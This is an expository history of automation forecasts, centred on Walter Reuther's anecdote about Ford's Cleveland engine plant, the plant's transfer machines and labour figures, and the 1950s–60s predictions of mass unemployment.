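# Automation Forecasts and Slow Adoption: From Ford's Cleveland Engine Plant to the Computer Productivity Paradox

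## What did Walter Reuther say at Ford's engine plant?

Automation is the use of machines to carry out and control a sequence of work with little human handling. Since the 1950s, managers, machine makers, union leaders and scholars have repeatedly expected it to replace large numbers of workers within a few years. The change has usually come later, on a smaller scale or in a different form than they expected, though in a few trades people did lose their work to it. The best-known episodes are American: Ford's engine plant in Cleveland, Ohio, which opened in the early 1950s; the automation scare of 1955 to 1966; the slow spread of tape-controlled machine tools and industrial robots; and the years in which companies spent heavily on computers while national productivity grew slowly. Writers on artificial intelligence now disagree about how far these cases serve as precedents.

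People have told this story almost since the word "automation" became common. A manager at the Cleveland plant shows the new machines to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW), and remarks that none of them pays union dues. Reuther answers that none of them buys cars either.

### The versions, in order

Most of the dated evidence comes from Garson O'Toole (2011), who traces quotations for Quote Investigator. It begins with a conference the UAW held in Detroit on 12 and 13 November 1954 to settle its demands for the next year's contract talks. The union's newspaper, United Automobile Worker (1954), reported 1,100 delegates, three of whom voted against the leadership's report on automation and the shorter working week. In January 1955 the union published the report as a 39-page booklet, UAW-CIO's *Automation* (1955), with an introduction by Reuther and a glossary.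 Page 6 has a short passage headed "Parable", an odd label for something that was supposed to have happened recently. In it, a company official at Cleveland points proudly to some automatic machines and asks Reuther how he will collect dues from them, and Reuther asks how the official will get them to buy Fords. The editors identify Reuther as president of the CIO, the federation of industrial unions to which the UAW belonged, and he had led both since 1952.

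The earliest dated printing O'Toole traced is in a Connecticut newspaper, the Sunday Herald, which ran the same dialogue on 28 November 1954, two weeks after the conference and before the booklet came out. Its columnist told readers that the story might not be true. The magazine Commonweal printed the exchange on 7 January 1955. On 23 January the New York Times reported that Reuther had told it in a recent speech, which is the first clear sign that Reuther himself, and not just someone in the union's education department, was telling the story.

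In March 1956 Time opened a long article on automation with the story and called it one of the subject's legends. In its version, the Ford executive jokes that "not one of these machines pays dues to the U.A.W." instead of asking a question, and Reuther retorts that not one of them buys new Ford cars.

Reuther kept retelling the story, never in quite the same way. In November 1956 he told social studies teachers in Cleveland about acres of machines, with an occasional worker at a switchboard watching coloured lights, and a manager who spoke with a touch of glee. He told it again to a Senate subcommittee in January 1958 and got a laugh by adding that people still made consumers in the old-fashioned way. His dates were inconsistent, as often happens when a good story is retold. In 1956 he said he had visited about three years earlier, when the plant had just opened, which means late 1953. In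 1958 he said the plant had opened in 1951 and that his visit was many years ago.

Reuther does not name the Ford man in any of these tellings, calling him "a company official" or "one of the management people". Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson and the head of the company, appears in the story much later. O'Toole's earliest example is a 1979 column in a Canadian newspaper, nine years after Reuther's death, in which "Henry Ford" shows off the machines. In December 2013, Rutger Bregman told the story in the Washington Post as a legend, now moved to the 1960s, in which Ford II leads the tour and asks about "those robots". *Quote in the News* (Lighter, 2014), a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces that passage beside O'Toole's finding. O'Toole found no persuasive evidence that Ford II was there, and suspects that some storyteller added him.

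The addition probably stuck because it has Reuther turning the first Henry Ford's own doctrine against his grandson. Charles Doyle, another member of the list, suggested that the joke plays on the elder Ford's wish for workers who could afford the cars they made. O'Toole (2014), in *Quote in the News*, agreed, quoting his promise of a car "so low in price that no man making a good salary" would have to go without one.

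Reuther is the only source for the exchange he said he had at Cleveland. The story was in print by the end of November 1954, and he repeated it for years. The conversation may well have taken place, but versions that include Henry Ford II or are set in the 1960s are embellished.

### Who buys the output?

The joke summarises an argument that the union made at length in the same report. Computers and Automation (1955), one of the first computer magazines, reprinted the text that spring without the joke. The union's central claim was that "increased productivity without increased total production is a formula for depression". Productivity here means labour productivity, or output per hour worked.

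Suppose the workers in a car factory double their hourly output while the factory's total output stays the same. The factory then needs half as many hours of work, so at the old hourly wage its wage bill also halves, but it has as many cars to sell as before. More generally, if *w* is the hourly wage and *a* is output per hour, wages can buy a fraction *w/a* of what the workers make, and that fraction shrinks whenever *a* grows faster than *w*. Somebody else must buy the rest, or it goes unsold and the factory cuts production.

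That much is arithmetic, but it leads to a slump only under several further assumptions, which people who quote Reuther's line rarely state.

The argument has to be about the whole economy, because it fails for a single company. *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, a 1965 companion piece to Robinson (1965) by Tom Kleene of the Detroit Free Press, compared the carmakers' payrolls with those of 1955. Kleene's figures imply that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler together employed about 850,000 people in the United States in 1955, when the industry built a record 7.9 million passenger cars. If every one of those employees had bought a new car that year, they would have bought about one in nine. Ford could have dismissed its entire workforce without losing many customers. The problem arises only if employers everywhere dismiss workers at once, so no single employer has a motive to hold back.

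The people who lose their jobs must also fail to find others at similar pay, since otherwise they could spend as much as before. And for those who stay, hourly wages must lag behind output per hour. This last premise was the one a union could do something about, and the UAW proposed to keep buying power level with productive capacity through collective bargaining.

The joke leaves out prices. If machines halve the labour in a car and the maker cuts the price, the same wages buy more cars. Benjamin Fairless, then chairman of U.S. Steel, made this argument against Reuther in 1955. Time's *Automation* reported his estimate that a 1955 car made at current wages with the tools of 1908 would cost well over $65,000. He asked how many cars would then be on the road and how many jobs would be left in Detroit. His reply is good as far as it goes, since the industry had customers in 1955 because earlier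 machines had made cars cheap. But it works only where companies pass the savings on, and the union had already named the case in which they would not, "an economy of low volume and high unit profits".

Even then, the money goes to the people who own and build the machines, and they can spend it. Demand falls short only if the owners save a good part of what the workers used to spend, businesses don't borrow those savings to build new plants, and the government doesn't make up the gap by spending more or taxing less. Whether all three happen at once depends on the year and on policy, not on the machines themselves.

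The union's main remedy was a guaranteed annual wage, under which a company would assure its workers of fifty-two weeks' pay a year, counting state unemployment benefit towards it. Because layoffs would then cost the company money, the union expected managers to bring in new machines when sales were growing and other jobs were open. It also expected the wage to give workers who still lost their jobs a year's income while they looked for work or retrained. *The CIO Faces Automation* (Dissent, 1955) quotes Reuther as saying that the programme would supply "a stabilized reservoir of purchasing power" during the transition. The union's next goal was a shorter week at the same pay, to spread the remaining hours over more people. Reuther still held to his diagnosis in 1967, when he told Congress that the economy "will break down" unless the country shares the gains of new technology more fairly,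 according to notes by CESJ, a group that campaigns for wider ownership of industry.

Reuther's argument concerns demand and does not address how many jobs a given machine removes, or when. He does not dispute the manager's premise that the machines at Cleveland had replaced dues-paying members, and goes straight to the effect on sales. One can accept or reject his reasoning and still expect automation to eliminate either few jobs or millions.

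### Four things that forecasters run together

Forecasts of how many jobs automation would affect, and when, depended on what people counted as automation, and in the 1950s they used the word loosely. Ford engineers introduced it at a conference in 1946, according to Time's *The Economy*. At a congressional subcommittee's hearings in 1955, a witness defined it narrowly as "the automatic handling of parts between progressive production processes". The subcommittee's members thought the essential new element might be feedback, in which sensors monitor the work and the machine corrects itself, for instance as a tool wears down. But in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), they chose to use the term for all new automatic and electronic processes, and for rapid technical advance and better know-how in general. American Machinist's *Automation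 kept quiet in 1954* (2004) recalls a blunter definition from an issue published four days before the union's conference, in which a manager at one of the big three carmakers, who asked the editors not to print his name, called automation "any operation that removes a man from production."

That last definition assumes that automation removes workers, which should be tested against evidence. What he had in mind is better called displacement, the loss of a particular job or task to a machine, whether or not total employment falls. The union's report said that in the foundry and engine divisions of one large car company, about 10,000 men were producing what had once taken more than 23,000, but a large rise in total production had prevented mass layoffs. In electronics, employment rose by 40 per cent between 1947 and 1952 while output rose by 275 per cent, so each worker produced about 2.7 times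 as much (3.75 divided by 1.4).

Automation can also displace people by keeping them from being hired, and layoff counts don't include them. The subcommittee noted that the American workforce was growing by more than 750,000 people a year, and that it would have to change its verdict on automation if new machines were reducing these newcomers' chances of finding work.

A forecast that machines will soon take people's jobs bundles together four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

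- **Capability** is what a machine can do in a demonstration or a well-chosen installation. An oil-industry spokesman whom the union quoted said that the average refinery would need 800 people without instruments and 12 if it used them to the fullest possible extent.
- **Sales** are what customers have bought. An economist told the union that sales of industrial recording and controlling instruments had doubled in 1951.
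- **Working use** is what runs day to day. Kleene quotes Henry Ford II in 1965 saying that none of the company's stamping plants was as automated as when Ford built it, since buyers now wanted so many sizes of car that the long production runs had gone.
- **Labour outcome** is what happens to jobs, hours and pay, as with the 10,000 men who did the work of 23,000 without mass layoffs.

Adoption belongs to the third of these. It is the share of possible users who regularly use a technology, so measuring it requires knowing the number of possible users, which early figures usually leave out. Robinson reported in February 1965 that at least 20,000 general-purpose computers were in use outside government, with about 500 more arriving each month. Those figures count machines, and calculating an adoption rate would also require knowing how many offices and factories could have used a computer but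 had none.

The union's report drew carefully on trade journals but moved too quickly from one claim to the next. It treats instrument sales as an indicator of "the rate of adoption" and adds that if the trend in spending continues, American industry "may be fully automated within a decade". It then cites another economist's claim that one man could do the work of five, so that 200,000 workers could match the output of the UAW's million members in the car industry. The report does include the qualification "if accurate". But the same passage puts the cost of instruments for all the plants built in 1950 at about $600 million, of which companies had spent roughly a tenth. Even brand-new plants therefore lacked about nine-tenths of the instruments they could have had, and those plants were a small part of all existing factories.

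Their opponents reasoned in the other direction, from employment figures to the effects of machines. According to Time, Fairless called the fear of automation "just plain silly" and pointed out that the number of telephone operators in the United States had grown by 159,000, or 79 per cent, between 1940 and 1950, just as dial telephones were spreading. But operator employment depended on how many more calls Americans were making as well as how much of the work the dial had taken over, so its growth does not prove that the machine displaced nobody, or that it would not do so later.

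The Cleveland plant was nearly everybody's favourite example of automation. According to the Newsweek figures the union used, it made twice as many engines as an old-style plant, with a tenth of the men. Taken literally, that is a twentyfold rise in output per man.

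## How automated was the Ford plant, and what happened to the jobs?

A twentyfold gain can apply to only part of the plant. At Cleveland, Ford automated the machining of the heaviest engine parts and their movement between machines. People still cast the iron, assembled and tested the engines, changed worn tools and repaired the equipment. More than 15,000 people worked on the site in the 1960s, over 10,000 of them in the foundry, according to Cleveland Historical's *Ford Engine Plant*, a short local history.

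### From molten iron to finished engine

The site is in Brook Park, a suburb of Cleveland. Ford opened the first engine building there in 1951, the foundry in 1952 and a second engine building in 1955.

The showpiece was the line that machined engine blocks, the big iron castings that hold the cylinders. Foundry workers melted scrap iron and poured it into moulds fitted with sand cores, which left hollows in the metal. They shook the sand off the castings and sent them to the engine building. A 1953 film described by Curbside Classic, a website about old cars, follows the castings to a 96-foot-long broaching machine in that building. A broach is a bar with rows of teeth, each row slightly higher than the last, so a single pass can cut a rough face nearly to size.

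The block then went through a series of transfer machines, which are lines of machine tools that move a part automatically from one cutting station to the next. A transfer machine repeats one short cycle all day:

1. A sliding bar pushes every block in the machine forward by one station.
2. Pins and clamps hold each block in an exact position.
3. At all the stations at once, powered heads move in and drill, bore or cut threads.
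4. The heads draw back, the clamps open, and the bar slides again.

Because every station cuts a different block at the same moment, the pace depends on the slowest operation, not on the number of operations. If the longest cut takes *t* seconds and the move takes *m* seconds, a finished block comes out every *t + m* seconds. In *Assets, Organizations, Strategies, and Traditions*, Hounshell (1999) found from Ford's internal records that executives planned for 4,000 to 4,500 engines a day. Over two eight-hour shifts, that is one engine every 13 or 14 seconds. Ford had to divide any cut that took longer among several stations or run lines side by side.

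In *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, a history of automation in car factories, Jürgens describes the first block line as nearly 400 metres long, with dozens of transfer machines and hundreds of different operations. One supervisor and two maintenance workers ran it. The maintenance workers mattered a great deal because when one machine in such a tightly linked line stops, the others stop too. If, for illustration, each of 30 linked machines were ready to run 98 per cent of the time and failed independently, the whole line would run only 0.98³⁰ of the time, or about 55 per cent. Engineers can limit the effect of a stoppage by keeping stocks of half-finished parts between sections, but somebody still has to replace worn tools and repair broken machines.

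Other devices carried and turned the parts between machines, and Ford's engineers first used "automation" to mean these devices. *Two-Directional Automation Device at the Ford Motor Company Cleveland Engine Plant*, a museum record from The Henry Ford, shows one in a photograph taken in January 1952. A caption in Nevins and Hill describes the control equipment as *The "electric brain" which directs the automated lines*, but it was not a computer. Computer-based controls were still in research laboratories, and Jürgens classes Cleveland's transfer machines as conventional mechanisation.

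After machining, workers assembled the engines by hand. Footage Farm's *Technique For Tomorrow Part 3 of 3*, a shot list for a film of the plant, describes men on a conveyor line attaching fuel pumps and other parts, then starting the engines to test them. It also describes men designing a new machine to take over repetitive jobs, and a crowd of workers crossing the car park at the end of a shift.

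### What was new about it

Machines had cut engine blocks at Ford with little human help for decades. In 1914 the company's Highland Park factory in Detroit had about 15,000 machines and 13,000 workers, and two visiting engineers wrote that there was "no hand work" on the cylinder castings. But each machine stood alone, and a worker had to load it, unload it and pass the part on.

Engineers usually measure automation as the share of steps in a given area that are automated. A 1950s study at Daimler-Benz found that machining there had already reached 60 to 80 per cent by this measure before and during the war. Jürgens assumes that Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, a model for German factories, was at a similar level. The Cleveland plant therefore increased automation mainly in handling. Newspaper readers who compared it with a workshop full of lathes and craftsmen had in mind a kind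 of factory that had long since disappeared.

Transfer machines weren't new either. Carmakers first experimented with them in the 1920s and 1930s, but they became dominant in American engine plants only in the 1940s and 1950s, according to Hounshell's *Automation, Transfer Machinery, and Mass Production in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (2000). The celebrated machine of the early 1950s therefore came at the end of an adoption that took roughly two decades from trial to general use, even in the part of the business that suited it best.

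Ford was open about using handling devices to replace workers. Delmar Harder, the vice president in charge of manufacturing, set up an Automation Department in April 1947 and told it to install a device if it cost less than $3,000 and would pay for itself within a year. Hounshell, in an earlier article quoted in *The Rise of The Machines, 1947* (GilPress, 2013), points out that $3,000 was 10 to 15 per cent more than a car worker earned in a year. In practice, each device therefore had to eliminate at least one worker. The total number of jobs lost remains uncertain.

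### The claims, and what each one counted

Reuther gave the most precise figure in October 1955, when he told Congress's Joint Committee on the Economic Report that 41 workers on an automatic engine-block line did a job that had once taken 117, a loss of 76 jobs, or 65 per cent. As Time reported his testimony, he did not say that the line was Ford's or that it was in Cleveland. His figure of 41 conflicts with the crew of three in Jürgens's account unless the two describe different lines or one leaves out workers, such as inspectors and machine tenders, whom the other includes.

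Several other figures reached the public through Robins (1955), *Automation – Menace or Promise?*, an article in the Trotskyist journal *Fourth International*. Robins wanted to show that the union's leaders were underplaying the danger, and called their forecast of one man doing the work of five "a conservative estimate". Robins named sources for many of the figures, mostly trade magazines, so readers can see what those figures covered.

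The union's report cites a Ford spokesman's statement that direct labour had fallen by 25 to 30 per cent. Direct labour is the time of people who work on the product itself. It excludes electricians, toolmakers and cleaners, whose numbers may rise as the number of machine operators falls, so the drop in total employment would be smaller. It is also unclear from Robins's quotation of the statement which operations the figure covers.

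Robins also reports a Ford spokesman as saying that labour savings would return the entire cost of the Cleveland modernisation in the first year. This is hard to believe of the whole plant. In November 1949 Ford's planners estimated that two new engine plants and a rebuilt one at the Rouge would cost $187.4 million. Cleveland replaced the two new plants in the final plan. Suppose it cost only a third of that estimate, or about $62 million. Ford's hourly workers averaged $106.68 a week in the mid-1950s, or about $5,500 a year, so recovering $62 million in a year would have meant saving the pay of about 11,000 workers. The plant later ran at full output with 4,500. Savings on materials or overheads might account for some of the return, but the spokesman was talking about labour. Perhaps he meant only the handling devices, which had to meet Harder's one-year rule, and people who repeated the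 remark left that out.

The most quoted claim is that about 500 men could produce half a million engines a year. Robins took this figure and a breakdown by trade from the October 1953 issue of the magazine Mill and Factory. About 100 of the 500 were cleaners and sweepers, and about 50 were carpenters and millwrights. The rest were lubrication and hydraulic specialists, machinists and toolmakers, pipefitters, electricians and electronic technicians. The list includes no engine testers, foundrymen or assemblers, although the film of the plant shows assemblers at work. It looks very much like a count of the maintenance staff, though Robins presents it as the workforce the plant required.

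Labour hours per engine are one way to check this. Five hundred men working 2,000 hours a year work a million hours in total, so if they made half a million engines, each would take two hours. The table compares this with what Ford achieved at other dates. The figures for 1914, 1926 and 1974 come from a 1978 study by William Abernathy, reported by Jürgens, and cover everyone in engine production at Ford's North American plants. The figures for Cleveland's first engine building are calculated from the staffing and output reported in the Associated Press's 2004 news story *Ford revs up idled engine factory*, again assuming eight-hour days and 2,000-hour years.

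| Date | What the figure covers | Hours of labour per engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Ford's engine production | 23.1 |
| 1926 | Ford's engine production | 16 |
| 1953 | The "500 men" claim for Cleveland | 2 |
| 1970s | First Cleveland engine building, 4,500 workers, up to 4,000 engines a day | 9 or more |
| 1974 | Ford's engine production | 9.5 |
| 2004 | First Cleveland engine building as refitted, 750 to 800 hourly workers, 325,000 engines a year planned | 4.6 to 4.9 |
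| 2008 | A Ford engine plant in the United States | 4.3 |

The two independent figures for the 1970s agree closely, at about nine hours. The 1953 claim, based on mistaking those 500 men for the whole workforce, is less than a quarter of that. It is also less than half of what Ford planned for the same building in 2004, after spending $350 million on computer-controlled equipment.

The table also shows far less than a twentyfold gain. Between 1926 and 1974, the hours needed to make an engine fell by two-fifths, so output per hour rose by about 70 per cent. Engines became more complicated over that period, so the fall in hours per engine understates how much labour Ford saved on a given cut or hole. But even a generous allowance for that would leave the gain far below twentyfold.

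### What a 65 per cent cut does to a payroll

Reuther's 41 and 117 could be exactly right and still make little difference to the size of the company. The effect on the total payroll is a product of three numbers:

*payroll cut = cut on the line × share of the company's workers on such lines × share of those lines converted*

If a tenth of a carmaker's employees worked on machining lines of this kind, and the company had converted 30 per cent of those lines, its payroll would shrink by 0.65 × 0.10 × 0.30, or just under 2 per cent. Only the 65 per cent comes from evidence. The other two figures are assumptions, though the 30 per cent has some support. Commercial Motor's *Complete Automation a Dream* reports that speakers at a conference of British production engineers thought automation applied to about 25 to 30 per cent of American production processes. For a company as large as Ford in 1955,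 with about 184,600 employees in the United States, the reduction would be about 3,600 jobs.

Doubling both assumed shares would raise the cut to 7.8 per cent, or about 14,400 jobs. That would be a serious loss, but far below the four jobs in five that the union's forecast implied.

Rising sales could also hide the loss completely. In the first case, selling 2 per cent more cars would restore the payroll, and a carmaker's sales can change by far more than that from one year to the next. On the converted line, output would have to rise to 2.85 times its original level before the line again employed 117 men. So a union official who had watched the line empty out and an executive who had seen the payroll hold steady could both be reporting accurately.

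### Ford's payroll nine years later

Kleene collected payroll figures from the companies in 1965. Ford had an average of 176,000 American employees in 1964, 8,600 (4.7 per cent) fewer than in 1955. Kleene attributed most of the drop to events that had little to do with automation. Ford had transferred a West Coast division, Aeronutronic, to a subsidiary that the total left out, and had closed defence operations in Chicago and Kansas City. Hourly workers also made up a growing share of Ford's payroll, the opposite of what one would expect if machines had been replacing factory workers.

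General Motors employed only 4,000 fewer people in 1964 than in 1955, but its hourly workforce fell by about 20,000, from 390,000 to 370,000. Growth in salaried staff made up most of the difference. Chrysler's workforce shrank from 165,000 to 104,000. Kleene attributes the drop to bad overstaffing, and Chrysler presumably did too. No outside count supports or contradicts this explanation, and a company making cuts that large probably didn't keep careful records of which workers machines replaced.

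These payroll figures make the mid-1950s forecasts look wrong, but they don't show that automation displaced few people. Factory sales of American motor vehicles rose 17 per cent, from 7.9 million in 1955 to 9.3 million in 1965, while the three big companies together had fewer employees in 1964 than in 1955. If output per worker had not risen, they would have needed well over 100,000 more people. Some of that saving came from transfer machines, and some came from other changes such as better layouts, simpler parts, work bought in from suppliers and a faster pace. Jürgens warns against crediting the industry's productivity growth mainly to automation, because harder work mattered as much in some periods.

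Managers had their own explanations for why the machines hadn't reduced the workforce more. One General Motors executive told Kleene that whenever a technical advance cut the hours needed to build a car, the company seemed to add a feature that put hours back, such as a tilting steering wheel. Another official pointed to clauses in the union's contracts that softened the effects of new methods on layoffs. A third thought a fall in car sales would affect the size of the workforce far more than automation had.

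Henry Ford II said that the company's stamping plants, which press sheet steel into body panels, had become less automated as the range of cars widened. This fits the way a transfer machine works. Each station cuts one feature in one place, so moving a bolt hole can mean rebuilding a station, and lengthening the engine can mean rebuilding the line. In the 1950s American carmakers began a "horsepower race", bringing out more powerful engines in quick succession, and Hounshell found that their transfer machines could not handle even minor design changes. In the late 1950s the industry responded with "building-block automation", which made the machines more flexible but only partly solved the problem. When the Associated Press visited Cleveland in 2004, the manufacturing manager said that a small change to a part could take several months with the old equipment. Switching to a different kind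 of engine would normally have meant closing the plant for years.

A demonstration didn't show a plant owner how the cost of a dedicated line depended on the length of the run. The line was cheapest per engine if it made one design in huge numbers for many years. With a shorter run, fewer engines shared the cost of the machine, and a worker with a general-purpose tool compared better. Ford could keep an engine-block line busy at Cleveland, but it had much more trouble doing this with body panels, which changed with fashion. Jürgens reports that final assembly in the average American car plant was still only 1.5 per cent automated in 1989.

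### The jobs that left Detroit

The national totals don't show what happened to the workers with the strongest grievance. Ford built the Cleveland plant partly to move engine work away from the Rouge, and it made little difference to someone in the Rouge's old Motor Building whether the job went to a transfer machine or to a worker in Ohio.

Hounshell's account of the decision shows how much Ford wanted to move work out of the Rouge. A strike there could stop the whole company, so after the war Ford's executives resolved to depend less on the plant and set a rule that it should supply no more than half of Ford's engines. In November 1949 they approved a plan for two new engine plants. Two weeks later Robert McNamara, then Ford's controller and later US secretary of defence, proposed dropping the rule, making the new six-cylinder engine at the Rouge and buying some of the castings from outside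 suppliers. He estimated that this would save $46 million. Harder disputed McNamara's costings point by point, and the executive committee rejected the main parts of the proposal on 2 December.

The committee also had Harder's comparison of sites, which found Detroit the cheapest based on land, taxes and freight. The comparison left out wages and what the company called labour efficiency. Ernest Breech, Ford's executive vice president, noted on his copy that labour efficiency was missing. The minutes record that a discussion followed but not what was said. By the end of the meeting, the committee had decided to build a single large plant, with its own foundry, in Cleveland.

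Local 600, the union branch at the Rouge, fought Ford's policy of moving work away. In 1951 the union sued, arguing that removing jobs broke Ford's contract with it, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 1953. The historian Thomas Sugrue describes the dispute in *The Origins of the Urban Crisis* (1996), a study of postwar Detroit. By his figures, employment at the Rouge fell from about 85,000 in 1945 to about 30,000 in 1960, and Detroit lost 134,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963 while its working-age population grew. Sugrue blames both automation and plant relocation, and shows that Black workers, whom employers kept in the most vulnerable jobs, suffered most.

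Machines did not eliminate all of those jobs, since people in Ohio and elsewhere were now doing some of the same work, but the fact that Ford's national payroll held up is no reason to ignore them. Relocation also made automation easier, because a company that has to build a new factory anyway can install the newest machines without tearing up a working line and can hire a new workforce to run them. According to the union's 1954 report, managers of the new automated plants preferred younger workers, so a fifty-year-old man from the Rouge could not count on following his job. The congressional subcommittee that heard Reuther's testimony was generally cheerful about automation, but it thought that industry, the unions and society owed help with retraining or moving to middle-aged workers whose skills became obsolete overnight.

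Five states and hundreds of communities competed for the plant. Brook Park won it and gained jobs that Detroit lost, and its own big losses began only decades later. The first engine building went from about 4,500 workers in the 1970s to 600 by 1996, after its engines polluted too much and used too much fuel to meet new regulations or compete with more modern designs. The foundry closed in 2010 because Ford now made most of its blocks of aluminium, and the second engine building closed in 2012, which left about 1,600 workers on the site. Better machines caused some of these losses, as the falling hours per engine show. But the foundry had employed far more workers than the automated block line ever displaced, and it lost most of its work when Ford switched to aluminium.

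### The work that remained

People who accepted that total employment would hold up often added that automation would improve jobs by turning machine minders into technicians. There was some evidence for this at Cleveland. According to Mill and Factory, Ford was short only of electronic technicians, so it hired electricians and trained them on the job and after work. General Motors told Kleene that it had one skilled tradesman for every six production workers, up from one for every ten just after the war. The company explained that its equipment took more people to maintain and that it was making more models.

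James Bright, who taught at Harvard Business School, was one of the few people to study the question plant by plant. In *Myths and Fallacies of Automation*, Bright (1957) argued that there was no such thing as an automatic factory, only degrees of automation. For *Automation and Management* (1958), he examined thirteen plants, chosen for having some of the most advanced production systems in the country, and devised a scale for comparing them.

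Bright's scale has seventeen levels of mechanisation. It runs from the bare hand through hand tools, power tools and machines with a fixed cycle to machines that measure their own work and, at the top, machines that correct themselves while working or even in advance. Bright rated each production step in order, including the loading and moving between machines, and drew the results as a profile. A plant that looked wholly automatic to visitors would have high levels where it cut metal and low levels where people lifted, inspected or packed. This was much more informative than asking whether a factory was automated, and it helps explain how Cleveland could have a block line that ran almost by itself on a site with thousands of workers.

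Bright's findings on skill contradicted what most managers were saying. Bright (1958), in *Does automation raise skill requirements?*, reported that the demands on an operator rise at first, as a worker moves from hand tools to a powered machine that still needs guiding. They then fall as the machine takes over the guiding, and at the higher levels of automation the operator may do little except watch. Maintenance sometimes required new skills, particularly in electrical work, but in the plants Bright studied this happened much less than people assumed. The thirteen plants were chosen for their advanced equipment, so they are not a representative sample of American industry, and Bright could not observe what became of the workers who had left. However, upgraded jobs should have been easiest to find in plants like these.

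GM's ratio of tradesmen to production workers contradicts Bright less than it seems to. A factory with ten operators per tradesman can reach a ratio of six to one by cutting four of every ten operators, without training anyone. The average skill of the workforce rises, but no individual worker has become more skilled, and the remaining operators may have duller jobs than before.

Denby (1960), in *Workers Battle Automation*, a pamphlet from the Detroit radical newspaper *News & Letters*, gathers complaints from car workers and others. Its headings are about stopwatches, loneliness and speed-up as much as about unemployment, and one reads "We Don't Use the Machine; The Machine Uses Us". Denby edited the paper and had a case to make, so the pamphlet is not reliable evidence of how common such feelings were. But it records objections to the work itself from people who still had their jobs, which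 payroll figures could not have answered.

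## Why did people in the 1950s and 1960s expect mass unemployment, and what happened instead?

People expected mass unemployment because they had seen or read about plants like Cleveland, and because unemployment really was rising. According to the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), it was 2.9 per cent of the labour force in 1953, the last year of the Korean War. It then rose in every recession and never fell all the way back, reaching 4.3 per cent in 1957, a fairly good year, and 5.6 per cent in 1960. It seemed natural to blame the machines. But by February 1966 the rate had fallen to 3.8 per cent (Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2014), even though companies had installed many more machines in the meantime.

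### What the forecasters expected

In August 1949, before Ford opened the Cleveland plant, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Reuther that new control devices would lead to "the factory without employees". Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), said that under the existing industrial system the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous". He guessed that the situation would become critical in ten to twenty years. He had just refused a large company's request for advice on making such devices. He offered to help the union without payment, whether it wanted to claim a share of the profits from the machines or to try to suppress them.

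John Diebold had a commercial interest in automation. His book *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory* (1952) grew out of his student work at Harvard Business School, and by 1955 he ran a consulting firm under his own name. He thought that computers and feedback controls had made the automatic factory practicable, but only for companies that redesigned their products and processes around the machines. He could charge for advice on that redesign, but the need for it was also a good reason to expect the change to take a long time, and he did not predict mass unemployment.

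In his October 1955 testimony, Reuther predicted that electronic controls would run "entire plants, offices or departments". Time reported his warning that the country would drift into "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression" unless the government started planning. People who quote him tend to leave out that condition. The UAW had already won a limited form of its guaranteed annual wage from Ford in that summer's contract. Other union leaders also linked the danger to a remedy. In March 1956 George Meany, head of the newly merged labour federation, the AFL-CIO, warned that a long period of re-tooling might cause widespread unemployment. *Another Industrial Revolution Predicted By American Labour*, a newspaper report of his views, says he described the guaranteed wage as insurance against it.

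The most quoted estimate of job losses came from John Snyder, president of U.S. Industries, which made automatic production machinery. He said that such machines were eliminating 40,000 jobs a week. He also set up a foundation with the machinists' union to study automation and help the workers it displaced.

In 1962 the social psychologist Donald Michael published a pamphlet called *Cybernation*, his word for the combination of computers and automatic machinery. He expected computers to take over office work and some middle management as well as factory jobs, so displaced factory workers could not just move into offices, and he doubted that retraining would solve the problem. Two years later the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of academics, writers and activists, went further in a memorandum to President Johnson. The committee, named for revolutions in cybernation, weapons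 and human rights, argued that machines would soon produce almost unlimited output with little human help, so the country could no longer rely on jobs to distribute income and should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

Herbert Simon, the Carnegie economist and computer scientist, is often listed with these people because of one sentence. In a 1960 essay, reprinted in *The Shape of Automation* (1965), he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This forecast of what machines could do was badly wrong, as no machine came close by 1980. But Simon did not expect mass unemployment, and he immediately added that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage.

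An example with invented numbers shows his reasoning. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 parts or do 10 repairs, while a person can make 5 parts or do 2 repairs. The machine is better at both, but each repair it does means 10 fewer parts, while each repair the person does means only 2.5 fewer. As long as the company has a limited number of machines, it gets the most from both by keeping the machines on parts and the person on repairs, so the person still has work even though the machines could do either job.

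Comparative advantage still gives people something to do if machines become plentiful and cheap, but it doesn't guarantee a wage they can live on. In the same example, the machine could do the person's two repairs in twelve minutes, so no employer will pay more for an hour of that person's work than it costs to run the machine for twelve minutes. Such low wages were a remote worry in the early 1960s, when automatic machinery was expensive and could do only a few things.

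### Did the forecasters' interests mislead them?

Most of these people had something at stake, and some of them found the word "automation" useful. Jason Resnikoff, a labour historian, argues in *Labor's End* (2021) that it named an idea about progress more than any particular technology. Managers applied it to many kinds of changes, including ones that left people working harder on fairly ordinary machines. Because technical progress seemed inevitable, calling a change "automation" made it look as if nobody had chosen it or could bargain over it. Union leaders and left-wing intellectuals mostly accepted the premise and argued about how to share the gains.

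*Industrial Relations and Automation* (Killingsworth, 1962) describes a 1959 agreement between the meat packer Armour and its two main unions to set up a $500,000 "Automation Fund" to study and ease displacement. The contract attracted wide attention, but automation in the strict sense had hardly reached the production side of meat-packing. Armour had just closed six obsolete plants and dismissed about 5,000 people to cut excess capacity. East Coast dockers were also bargaining over "automation", which there mostly meant large containers that workers packed and unpacked away from the waterfront.

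The Armour case also shows that "automation" was more than a managers' slogan, since the unions used the word too and won a fund and a joint committee by doing so. Ralph Helstein, who led one of the two unions, later signed the Triple Revolution memorandum.

Self-interest doesn't explain the bad forecasts, because people with nothing to sell did no better. Wiener had turned down a fee, and his forecast was as gloomy as anyone's. Michael and most of the Triple Revolution's signers had no machines to sell and no contract to negotiate. People with much the same interest also disagreed with each other. Snyder and Diebold both made a living from automation, but only Snyder forecast enormous job losses. His number may have helped sell his machines, since customers buy them to save labour, but it also gave Congress a reason to regulate or tax them.

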